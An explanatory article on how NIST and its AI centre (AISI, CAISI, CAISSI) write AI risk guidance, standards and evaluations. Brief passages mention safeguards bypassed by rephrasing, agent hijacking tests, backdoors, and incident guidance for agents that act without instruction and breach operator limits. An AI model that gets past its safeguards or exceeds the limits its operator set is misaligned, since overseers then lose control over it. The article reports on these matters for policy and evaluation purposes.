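# The role of national standards institutes in AI evaluation and technology assessment

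## What a national standards institute does and how AI came into its work

A national standards institute is a public body responsible for a country's measurement science, and often for supporting its technical standards. In the United States this is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in Britain the National Physical Laboratory, and in Germany the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt. These institutes have traditionally ensured that a kilogram, a volt or a second means the same thing in every factory and laboratory. NIST now also writes guidance on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), develops ways to measure AI systems and tests particular models. Some of its findings bear on national security decisions, including which American technology may go abroad. People disagree about how large a part NIST should play in such decisions.

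### Five jobs that people confuse

Most technical products involve five kinds of work that public debate tends not to distinguish. All five apply to cigarette tobacco, which makes it a convenient example.

Measurement science, or metrology, establishes how to measure something and how uncertain the result is. For example, NIST supplies SRM 3223, a tobacco filler reference material for checking measurements of inorganic constituents. Documentary standards are agreed written specifications or practices, such as the steps a laboratory should follow when it analyses tobacco. Committees of companies, officials and specialists write most of these standards, and compliance is usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. In accreditation, assessors examine a laboratory's staff, equipment and procedures to decide whether it is competent to run a given test. Product testing applies the method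 to a particular item, such as one brand of cigarette. Regulation creates legal duties and penalties. The US Food and Drug Administration requires tobacco companies to report harmful constituents and can act against those that don't.

The reference material shows why a shared measurement is useful in commerce. Suppose a buyer's laboratory finds 1.2 micrograms of some metal per gram of tobacco, while the seller's laboratory finds 0.9 in the same shipment. Both then analyse a reference material with a certified value of 1.0. The seller's instrument reads 1.0 and the buyer's reads 1.3, so the buyer's instrument reads about 30% too high. If the error is proportional, the buyer's corrected figure for the shipment is 1.2 divided by 1.3, or about 0.92, which is close to the seller's 0.9. The two sides can resolve most of their disagreement by trusting the certificate, without having to trust each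 other. Laboratories lack this common check where no such material exists, and NIST lists the detection of sesame allergen as one such gap.

The certificate establishes how much metal the tobacco contains. Whether that amount is acceptable depends on the contract or the regulator. NIST's work on AI also separates findings from decisions, but the separation is much harder to maintain there.

NIST does four of the five jobs in some form. Its core work is measurement. *NIST Strategy Overview* (Szakal, 2026) counts nearly 600 calibration services and more than 1,100 reference materials. On documentary standards, NIST writes its own guidelines, contributes to the work of standards bodies and represents US government positions in international discussions. It accredits laboratories through a voluntary national programme, NVLAP. Its product testing is narrower. CyberScoop (2026) describes a NIST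 laboratory that tests and validates the government's encryption.

NIST's founding statute, codified in the U.S. Code as *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024), sets it up within the Department of Commerce as a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory". Through NIST's director, the Secretary of Commerce also serves as the President's principal adviser on standards policy related to competitiveness and innovation. NIST lists assisting industry first among its statutory functions. It is not a regulator, and none of these roles gives it the power to license AI models, block their release or fine their developers. Its documents can still acquire legal force when Congress, a regulator or a purchaser makes compliance compulsory, so a company may have little choice in practice about following a "voluntary" standard.

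### What an AI evaluation is

An evaluation is a planned test of how an AI system behaves. Testers begin with a question, such as whether a model can find security flaws in software. They turn the question into tasks, run the model on those tasks under recorded conditions, score the output and interpret the scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so testers can use it to compare several systems. An evaluation may use several benchmarks or none. Testers might instead spend weeks trying to get around a model's safeguards, or measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than without it.

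In July 2026, for example, NIST began a programme called *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, in which researchers volunteer models for testing on image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST supplies common data, metrics and scoring, so differences between results should not come from developers choosing their own tests. It also keeps the test data "blind", meaning that the developers have not seen it. This guards against contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce memorised answers, and its score will overstate what it can do with new material.

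A benchmark is the closest thing AI has to a reference material, but the similarity is limited. A reference material such as tobacco filler contains a certified quantity of metal, with a stated uncertainty, while there is no certified quantity of "reasoning ability" to check a reasoning test against. A score of 80% shows how a model did on those tasks under those conditions, and any broader conclusion needs a separate argument.

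### How AI entered NIST's remit

NIST's public page on AI dates from 2017, but Congress gave the work a specific legal basis in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a larger defence statute. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the Act added section 278h-1 to the title that contains NIST's founding statute. The section directs NIST to support voluntary AI standards and to develop a voluntary risk framework, which NIST published in January 2023 as the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF).

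In November 2023 the Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes its focus as understanding and defining the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on reducing them. The institute came from executive action rather than the 2020 Act, so the next administration could rename and redirect it without Congress's approval.

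The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. A few days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a different name, which kept the word "safety", and a draft press release that left the body's responsibilities largely unchanged. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". At an awards ceremony on 27 May, he had described a place where people could ask whether someone had checked a model. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as adding, "we're not going to regulate it".

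CAISI stayed within NIST and continued much of the earlier work, including testing models for dangerous capabilities and developing guidelines. It still relied on voluntary agreements with AI companies. In its statement, the Department of Commerce asked CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "safety" does not appear in the list of CAISI's six tasks, which refers to security throughout.

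The larger change was in the duties the department added alongside testing. CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in the government. It was to assess the AI systems of adversaries as well as American ones, follow the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition, and look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and "malign foreign influence". It was also to represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to help ensure US dominance of international AI standards. These last two duties are advocacy, which fits a little awkwardly with measurement because a measurement laboratory does not normally promote one side's products.

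Carvao (2025) read the renaming as a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. That description fits the stated purposes better than the technical work, which changed less than the new name suggests. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then pushed further in the same direction. The plan names the institute in more than 25 actions, according to a NIST slide presentation (2026). These include building national security evaluations and testing leading Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points.

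The next change of name was less specific to the centre. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the new term applies to official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

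The technology is also the same, because the order's definition of SI incorporates the 2020 Act's definition of AI: a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. A program that recommends films could meet this definition, which sets a much lower bar than the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence", an intellect beyond human abilities. The definition may change. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new one for Congress.

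Usage has been uneven since. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some agencies still used "AI". NIST updated its topic page the day after the order, and the page is now titled *Super intelligence*, but it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

In 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its mission barely changed, whereas the 2025 change had redirected the centre. The six tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable difference is that the current list has "NIST staff" in two places where the 2025 list named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

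### CAISSI and the Information Technology Laboratory

CAISI is only one of the groups at NIST that work on AI. The Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), one of NIST's main laboratories alongside those for physical measurement, materials and engineering, also does so, though most of its work is broader than AI. The National Academies, for example, describe an ITL division that develops methods for evaluating software and has projects on voting security.

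In March 2026 NIST set out the two groups' priorities. ITL's were to change how people measure the trustworthiness of AI systems, help organisations make informed decisions about using AI, support new applications and make the United States dominant in technical standards. CAISI's more strategic list covered the spread of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, secure deployment and the protection of US AI from adversaries.

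The projects differ accordingly. CAISI was testing leading American and Chinese models on software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and measuring how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with some independence. It also chaired a taskforce on national security testing whose members included the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. ITL ran AITE's predecessors as part of a long portfolio of evaluations. These included a programme on generative AI covering text, images, video and code, and another, ARIA, that helps organisations assess the effects of the AI they deploy.

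The two groups' work overlaps. Both test systems, and CAISI also drafts guidelines, including one on automated evaluations that was open for comment that March. Roughly, ITL develops measurement methods for anyone who builds or uses AI, while CAISI examines the most capable models with a focus on the government's own security and competitive concerns. Readers who see a reference to "a NIST evaluation" may need to check which group produced it.

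### Export controls and the Commerce Department

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to transfer certain goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. Officials may approve an exporter's application, attach conditions or refuse it. For instance, the US Department of Commerce authorised sales of advanced American chips to G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia. The approvals covered the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

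The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS and NIST are separate bodies within the Commerce Department, each led by its own under secretary, who reports to the Secretary of Commerce. Of the two, only BIS can impose a licence requirement. A NIST finding that a model is dangerous, or that a Chinese competitor has caught up, doesn't change anyone's legal obligations until BIS or another authority acts on it. But the department meant the two to work together. Its 2025 statement named BIS among the bureaus with which NIST's CAISI would "regularly collaborate and coordinate".

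## Writing AI risk guidance and standards with industry

NIST can't order a company to manage the risks of its AI systems, so it writes guidance and tries to make it useful enough that companies will choose to follow it. Companies, universities and advocacy groups help with the drafting, which makes the advice more practical. People are also more likely to use a document they have worked on. But involving these groups takes time, and it gives businesses a say in what the government will advise them to do. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is an example of this process.

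### From mandate to publication

The work began with the mandate Congress gave NIST in the 2020 Act. According to Mondaq's *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST issued a request for information in late July 2021, a public notice asking anyone interested what a future document should cover. NIST then held a workshop and in December published a concept paper, a short outline that people could criticise before NIST had a full text.

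NIST released the first full draft of its AI risk management framework in March 2022 and took comments until 29 April. Those comments and a second workshop shaped the next draft, which NIST published that August with a draft "playbook" of suggested actions. According to FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft*, NIST had simplified the material on risk thresholds and on the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and invited people to evaluate the framework's effectiveness. A third workshop followed in October. NIST published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, 18 months after the request for information.

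NIST received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations, according to *NIST Rolls Out AI Risk Management Framework*. The commenters included ITI, a trade association for large technology companies, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Comment to NIST on the AI Risk Management Framework* combined general criticism with notes on particular pages.

NIST's staff read the comments on the *AI Risk Management Framework* and decided what to change. Nobody outside NIST voted on the text, though the agency describes the process as "consensus-driven" on its web page for the framework. NIST also published the comments, so an outsider with enough time can compare what a company asked for with what it got.

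### The four functions in a hospital

In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. The framework divides the work of managing risk into four functions:

- **Govern** covers the policies, training and responsibilities that an organisation needs whatever systems it uses.
- **Map** establishes what a particular system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
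- **Measure** covers testing the system and tracking its risks.
- **Manage** covers deciding which risks to treat first, how to treat them and whether to use the system at all.

These functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of them a sentence long. Organisations may pick the ones that suit them. NIST expects most users to start with govern and then map, and to return to earlier steps as they learn more.

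Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying a triage model, which reads emergency patients' vital signs and intake notes and flags the urgent cases.

Under the govern function, the hospital names an executive who will answer for the decision, adds the model to its inventory of AI systems, checks which laws apply and trains its staff. Because the model comes from an outside vendor, the hospital also needs a plan in case it fails, such as going back to triage by nurses alone.

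Under map, staff write down how the emergency department will use the model and what they know about its limits. They ask nurses and patients what could go wrong, and a nurse points out that intake notes are shorter and less reliable for patients who speak little English. The hospital also sets its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it will accept. The model must not miss a larger share of urgent cases than the nurses do, overall or among patients who speak little English. NIST expects a first go/no-go decision at the end of this step, and the hospital decides to go ahead with testing.

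Under measure, the hospital runs the model on the records of 500 past patients who turned out to need urgent care. NIST regards it as best practice to separate the people who build and use a model from those who verify it, so the hospital's statisticians run the test. The results, which are invented here, might look like this:

| Patients | Urgent cases | Missed by nurses | Missed by model |
|---|---|---|---|
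| Fluent in English | 420 | 42 (10%) | 24 (6%) |
| Little English | 80 | 8 (10%) | 16 (20%) |
| All | 500 | 50 (10%) | 40 (8%) |

The model does better than the nurses overall, but it misses twice as many urgent cases among patients who speak little English. This exceeds the hospital's tolerance. The statisticians also need to count false alarms among non-urgent patients, since a model that flagged every patient would miss no urgent cases.

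Under the manage function, the hospital could reject the model, ask the vendor to improve it or restrict its use. If nurses alone triage the patients who speak little English and the model triages the others, the expected number of misses falls to 24 + 8, or 32. Assuming the false alarms are tolerable, the hospital chooses this option. It records the remaining risk, gives staff a way to switch the model off and repeats the test after each update. It also keeps checking results in daily use, because measurements in a controlled setting may not match those on a busy night.

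The hospital set the rule that decided the case, because NIST deliberately prescribes no risk tolerance and leaves that to laws, professional practice and the organisation itself. Another hospital could also follow the framework, going through the same four functions, but look only at the overall figures and use the model for everyone.

### Profiles and the political revision

A profile adapts a framework to a particular technology or sector. The AI RMF's generative AI profile, NIST AI 600-1, covers systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST posted a draft in April 2024 and received comments from Amazon, the American Bankers Association, music publishers, the AI safety group Apollo Research and private individuals. It published the final version on 26 July, less than three months after the draft. The profile sets out twelve risks, including confabulation (false statements that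 a model presents confidently), and suggests actions to manage them under the framework's four functions.

The framework is now under revision. According to a notice above the online edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST will probably remove the category under govern that calls for organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". It is harder to predict what will happen to the material on fairness. Managing harmful bias is one of the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI, and it isn't on the plan's list. The hospital in the example would have a clinical reason to compare groups of patients whatever NIST called the comparison. The generative AI profile may need more rewriting,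 since its twelve risks include environmental impacts and "information integrity", which covers misinformation.

NIST was still working on the revision in August 2026, so version 1.0 remained the current text. NIST had originally planned a formal review by 2028.

NIST has kept adding guidance. In April 2026 it released a concept note for an AI RMF profile on critical infrastructure. It is also writing a Cyber AI Profile, which builds on its Cybersecurity Framework rather than the AI RMF and covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and countering attackers who use AI. As ExecutiveGov reported, NIST published a concept paper for this profile in February 2025, held a workshop in April and then met interested organisations through the middle of the year. The document it published in December was still a preliminary draft, and NIST scheduled another workshop for January 2026. In November,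 NIST (2026) opened a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems, including agents, for comment until 18 December. The taxonomy is meant to provide a common vocabulary for later standards.

### Guidance on deliberate misuse

The AI RMF is for any organisation that builds or uses AI. NIST AI 800-1 is mainly for developers of large general-purpose models and covers deliberate misuse of those models. Its second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), sets seven objectives. Developers should identify how someone might misuse a model, plan for it, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards and disclose what they have done.

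The draft concerns marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what malicious people could already do. A model adds little by repeating a chemistry textbook, but it could add much more by working out why someone's attempt failed. The institute acknowledged that this risk is hard to assess, because developers often lack expertise in weapons and realistic tests may be too dangerous or unethical to run. It also described safeguards as "often brittle", because a model that refuses a harmful request may comply when the user rephrases it.

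The first draft came out in July 2024, and more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent comments. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the changes made in response. The institute added appendices on measuring misuse risk, on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. It also adapted the advice for developers of open models, which anyone can download, and wrote new material for cloud providers and others in the supply chain. The second draft appeared on 15 January 2025 and relied partly on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked five days later.

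### How companies take part

Anyone can comment on a NIST draft. Organisations that want to be more involved can join NIST's consortium, which began in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium with about 200 partners, according to The National, and grew to more than 280 members. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract that lets a federal laboratory and an outside organisation share staff, equipment and results. The laboratory cannot pay its partner, so members must cover their own costs, which is easier for a large company such as Microsoft than for a patients' charity.

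In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and gave it six task groups. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists their subjects:

- a preliminary draft standard on test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checks that a system works and suits its use
- annotation for AI risks and validity
- evaluation and measurement methods
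- bias and other limitations of generative AI
- documentation cards for AI systems
- chemical and biological security

NIST said the new name reflected a wider set of goals, including innovation and adoption, and would help it carry out the AI Action Plan. The new name omits the word "safety", but the groups on bias and on chemical and biological security still cover some of that subject.

NIST admits new members on a first-come, first-served basis if they have relevant technical capabilities and submit a complete letter of interest. This rule is simple and hard to manipulate, but it does nothing to balance the membership. By contrast, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private body that coordinates voluntary US standards, requires committees writing American National Standards to seek a balance of interests.

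Members can also review work they helped develop. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) is a trade body whose members include AI developers. In its comments on the draft generative AI profile, SIIA (2024) called the text "a strong foundation" and added that, as a consortium member, it was pleased to take part in developing it. The association was open about its role and did nothing improper, but its praise is weak evidence that the profile is good.

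### A faster route for AI incidents

In October 2026, NIST's CAISSI published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaches the limits its operator set. The ten practices are voluntary and follow five stages: preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting.

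NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May, attended by more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The workshop covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The practices came out about five months later, whereas the AI RMF took 18 months to go from the request for information to the final text.

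It is unclear how much the workshop contributed to the practices. NIST published its report on the event, IR 8621, on 2 November, after the practices had appeared, and the report still describes new incident-readiness resources for model developers as future work. The three agencies were able to work quickly partly because they were writing for a small group of specialised organisations and could build on NIST's existing guidance for cybersecurity incidents. They also said they expected new technical solutions to keep changing the details.

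Publishing a document quickly gives the people who have to apply it less time to find its mistakes. This seems reasonable for a problem that is changing this fast, as long as the agencies revise the text. It would be less reasonable for general guidance that hospitals and banks rely on for years in their contracts and training.

### From guidance to an international standard

The AI RMF isn't strictly a documentary standard. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) uses the international definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology.

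Countries take part in SC 42 through their national standards bodies, such as ANSI for the United States. A US committee called INCITS/AI, whose members come from companies, government and universities, works out the American position. National delegations then debate successive drafts and vote on the final ones, with one vote per country. The process commonly takes about three years. SC 42's publications include a standard on AI concepts and terminology from 2022 and guidance on risk management from 2023. NIST contributes to this work and also based the AI RMF's definition of an AI system partly on the 2022 standard.

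Since 2025 NIST has tried to speed up the early stages of standards development with "zero drafts". NIST collects views on a topic, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body, which can change it through its normal process. The first topics were documentation of datasets and models, and TEVV, on which the consortium now has a task group. Because committees tend to amend a draft rather than start again, zero drafts give NIST, and the companies that helped it, considerable influence over the structure and vocabulary of the standard. This influence is presumably part of why zero drafts appeal to a government that wants to dominate technical standards.

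In February 2026, CAISI began a similar effort on agents, the AI Agent Standards Initiative. It supports industry-led standards, American participation in international committees, the development of open protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters because a bank that receives a payment instruction from an agent needs to know whose agent it is and what the owner has authorised. Like earlier efforts, the initiative started with a request for information, in this case on security, and a concept paper, in this case on identity.

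European AI standards have a different legal function. The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards that turn those duties into technical requirements. Once the Commission has published references to these standards in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows them meets the legal requirements they cover (a "presumption of conformity"). A provider may ignore the standards, but it must then show compliance another way.

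The European committee can't adopt everything from SC 42 because ISO and the Act treat risk differently. ISO's general definition of risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice are usually an organisation's own, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could manage the risk to its own objectives very well by buying insurance, but that would not prevent harm to people.

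A late standard also has greater consequences in Europe because it can delay the law, whereas a late NIST profile leaves companies without some advice. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and that November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because the standards weren't ready.

### How anyone would know that a standard works

NIST has observed that most standards bodies do not track a standard's impact after completing it, as Lane (2024) notes in *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*. Lane, an economist at New York University, wrote the paper for NIST and developed it into the 2026 report, NIST GCR 26-069, which draws on a method economists use to evaluate social programmes.

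The method begins with a theory of change, a written account of how an intervention should produce its results. For a standard, the inputs include experts' time and existing research, the activities are the committee's work, and the output is the published standard. Next come the outcomes, starting with whether organisations adopt the standard, and then the goals, such as cheaper innovation or more trustworthy systems. A standards body controls only the steps up to publication. Writing out the steps in advance shows what data to collect at each one, and later helps to explain a failure. If few organisations adopt a standard, for instance, it may have been too complicated or arrived too late.

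Lane illustrates this with entity resolution, which means working out whether records in different databases refer to the same person or thing. One agency may list "Jane Smith, 12 Oak Street" and another "J. Smyth, 12 Oak St". Every row in one file must be compared with every row in the other, so two files of 25 rows produce 625 pairs, and two files of a million rows produce a trillion, far too many to check by hand. Agencies therefore use AI, and its mistakes can lead them to deny somebody a benefit or put false information in a patient's record. Standards might help by giving agencies common terms for the techniques, agreed ways to report errors and benchmark datasets for checking the tools.

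To find out whether a standard did help, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it, which is the counterfactual. Suppose some agencies adopt an error-reporting standard and their rate of wrong matches falls from 6% to 3% in a year. It would be tempting to credit the standard with all three percentage points. But if the rate at similar agencies without the standard fell from 6% to 4%, because everyone's software was improving, the estimated effect is only one point:

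(6 − 3) − (6 − 4) = 1

This is a difference-in-differences estimate, so it assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the standard. There is good reason to doubt this when standards are voluntary, because agencies that choose to adopt one may already be better run or more worried about errors. Lane identifies other difficulties. Many products follow several standards at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of one. A measure of error that makes sense in farming may be wrong for hiring, and a result from one sector may not hold in another.

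Even adoption is hard to observe. An evaluator can count downloads, purchases and citations, survey likely users, or check whether companies' published documents match what the standard prescribes. But people download many documents they never use. In an interview for GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, Lane warned that if you simply ask for standards, "you're going to get a lot of standards", whether or not anyone adopts them. Results may also take years to appear. In agricultural research the most common wait for a return was 11 to 20 years, and the technology an AI standard covers could be out of use by then.

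According to the report, nobody has yet applied Lane's proposed method to AI standards or any other standards. NIST promised in the AI RMF to work with others to evaluate the framework's effectiveness, but there is still no good estimate of how much harm it has prevented. Lane's 2024 paper discusses measuring "bias", but the corresponding passage of the 2026 report refers to "systematic errors". Lane may have had technical reasons for the change, though it also suits the administration's preferences.

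### Criticisms and the evidence from state laws

Critics often complain that NIST's guidance is vague, and the hospital example shows what they mean. Some also find it evasive. In *NIST Seeks Comments on Draft AI Guidance Documents*, a forum discussion of the drafts NIST released in April 2024, one reader objected that the draft on secure software development never mentioned that releasing a powerful model could itself be dangerous. The usual defence is that a document for every sector can't set thresholds for all of them, and that profiles and specialised guidance will fill the gaps. NIST AI 800-1 partly supports this defence, since its first draft, three months after that discussion, dealt with the danger the reader had raised. But it also suggests NIST can be specific when it wants to be, which weakens the excuse for the vaguer parts of its other guidance.

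The complaint about company influence is harder to settle. Companies know how their systems work, and guidance written without them would probably contain more mistakes. Publishing comments makes their lobbying visible, but large firms can still lobby more than others because they can pay people to answer every request and attend every workshop. Influence over guidance is less worrying than influence over test results, since readers can judge advice more easily than they can repeat an evaluation.

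NIST also produces guidance more slowly than the technology changes. It published the AI RMF two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the generative AI profile took another 18 months. The framework's general approach still applied well enough that NIST could extend it without starting again, but a company that wanted detailed advice on chatbots in 2023 had to find it elsewhere.

The most obvious limitation is that NIST can't enforce its guidance, but regulators can write their own rules on the same subject. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for assessing how banks use AI, covering areas from data governance to human oversight (OCC, 2026). A bank can't ignore its examiners as easily as it can ignore a NIST publication. Courts may also take NIST's guidance into account. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft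 Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* warns that the Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and for plaintiffs who accuse a company of carelessness.

State legislatures have written the AI RMF into law. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required organisations using high-risk systems to have a risk management programme and named the AI RMF as one standard for judging that programme. A company that discovered and corrected a violation could also cite its compliance with the framework in its defence. Colorado postponed the Act before it could take effect, so it is evidence of how legislators regarded the framework but not of the framework's effects.

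The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, offers better evidence. It protects a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, provided the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. This gives companies a legal reason to follow a voluntary document. That isn't evidence that following the profile makes AI systems safer, which would take the kind of comparison Lane proposes. The law refers to the profile's "most recent version", so if NIST deletes the passages on misinformation, companies will no longer need to follow them to qualify for protection, and the Texas legislature will not have voted on the change.

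## Designing an evaluation that measures what it claims to

NIST asks organisations in its risk framework to measure their AI systems but leaves most of the method to them. On 30 January 2026, CAISI began to fill this gap with a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff, but also for people who buy AI systems based on tests run by others.

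NIST took comments until 31 March and does not seem to have published a later version; in early December it listed none among CAISI's announcements. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published its own guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which still cites the January draft. The network built on NIST's text and added practical detail, so it makes sense to read the two together.

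### The decision and the ability

Evaluators should first write down which decision the result will inform. A company choosing a customer service chatbot needs to know how each candidate performs on an ordinary day, while an official worried about cyberattacks needs to know the most that a persistent attacker could get out of a model. The two could reasonably want different prompts, budgets and scores when testing the same model. Aims can also differ within one use, as in the network's example of software that screens job applicants. An employer afraid of missing good candidates wants high recall, meaning the software finds most of the suitable people. One trying to save interviewers' time wants high precision, meaning most of the people it selects are suitable.

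The evaluators then define the ability they want to measure, called the construct. "Knowledge of biology" is too vague to test, so they might narrow it to "answering graduate-level biology questions without looking anything up", which also limits what anyone can conclude from the score. The definition should state what it leaves out, and evaluators should measure separate skills separately. For example, if a mathematics test consists of long word problems, a model may fail because it misunderstands the text.

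A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and external validity if its results hold outside the test. It can have one without the other. A biology exam may accurately measure a model's knowledge but provide little evidence of whether the model could help someone with a failed laboratory experiment. The network therefore advises evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures the ability directly, is only related to it, or predicts some later outcome. If the benchmark is only related to the ability, evaluators need other evidence of the connection, such as the judgement of subject experts.

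### Which type of test to use

Automated benchmarks are usually the cheapest option. Software poses the questions and scores the answers, so evaluators can test many models on thousands of items in the same way. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that CAISI considers benchmarks most suitable for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They work less well if the answer is subjective, the situation keeps changing or a person takes part. Their convenience may also lead evaluators to measure whatever a computer can easily score.

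Tests on secret data are better when developers might otherwise have trained their models on the questions, deliberately or not. NIST's AITE programme offers such tests to owners of data as well as to developers. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), the owners learn how leading models perform on their task without having to run an evaluation, and NIST will publish the results. Executive Gov reports that NIST will accept very few additional tests and models in the first phase, so AITE is still largely a trial of the procedure. Because the questions are secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes and have to trust that NIST has.

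An organisation with an unusual use for AI may find that no existing test fits. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft method for this situation, NIST AI 200-2, which was open for comment from August to October. The method has four stages, in which an organisation states its aims ("articulate and organize"), designs measurements to suit them ("define and construct"), runs the tests ("apply and measure") and works out what the results mean for its decision ("synthesize and interrogate"). The tests, or "events", can be of several kinds. For example, a hospital could run a triage model on old records and then watch nurses use it during trial shifts, and both would produce data on missed urgent cases.

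The draft includes a warning about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, worries that companies will make the framework itself a target, showing that they completed the four stages without learning much about their system. The framework's flexibility adds a related problem, because an organisation that designs its own test can design an easy one, and its results will rarely be comparable with anyone else's. The method therefore suits a hospital deciding about its own triage model better than a government ranking models from several companies.

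Field tests show what happens when people use a system for their own purposes. NIST (2025) piloted its ARIA programme with three harmless tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips. Each task stood in for something more serious, with spoilers, for example, representing private or dangerous information that a system should withhold. NIST tested the applications with scripted prompts, with red teamers (people who try to make a system misbehave) and with field testers, who chatted for as long as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire. Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues.

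The three methods gave quite different results. On a risk scale from 0 to 10, one meal planner scored 6.30 with scripted prompts and 2.80 in the field, while a television application scored 2.29 and 4.29. In NIST's published examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three, so the meal planner's overall score came entirely from eight scripted messages about Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs. Field testers also gave the meal and travel applications lower risk scores than the annotators did, perhaps because users don't notice some of the mistakes. The pilot was too small to show how safe these applications are, but its results support using more than one method.

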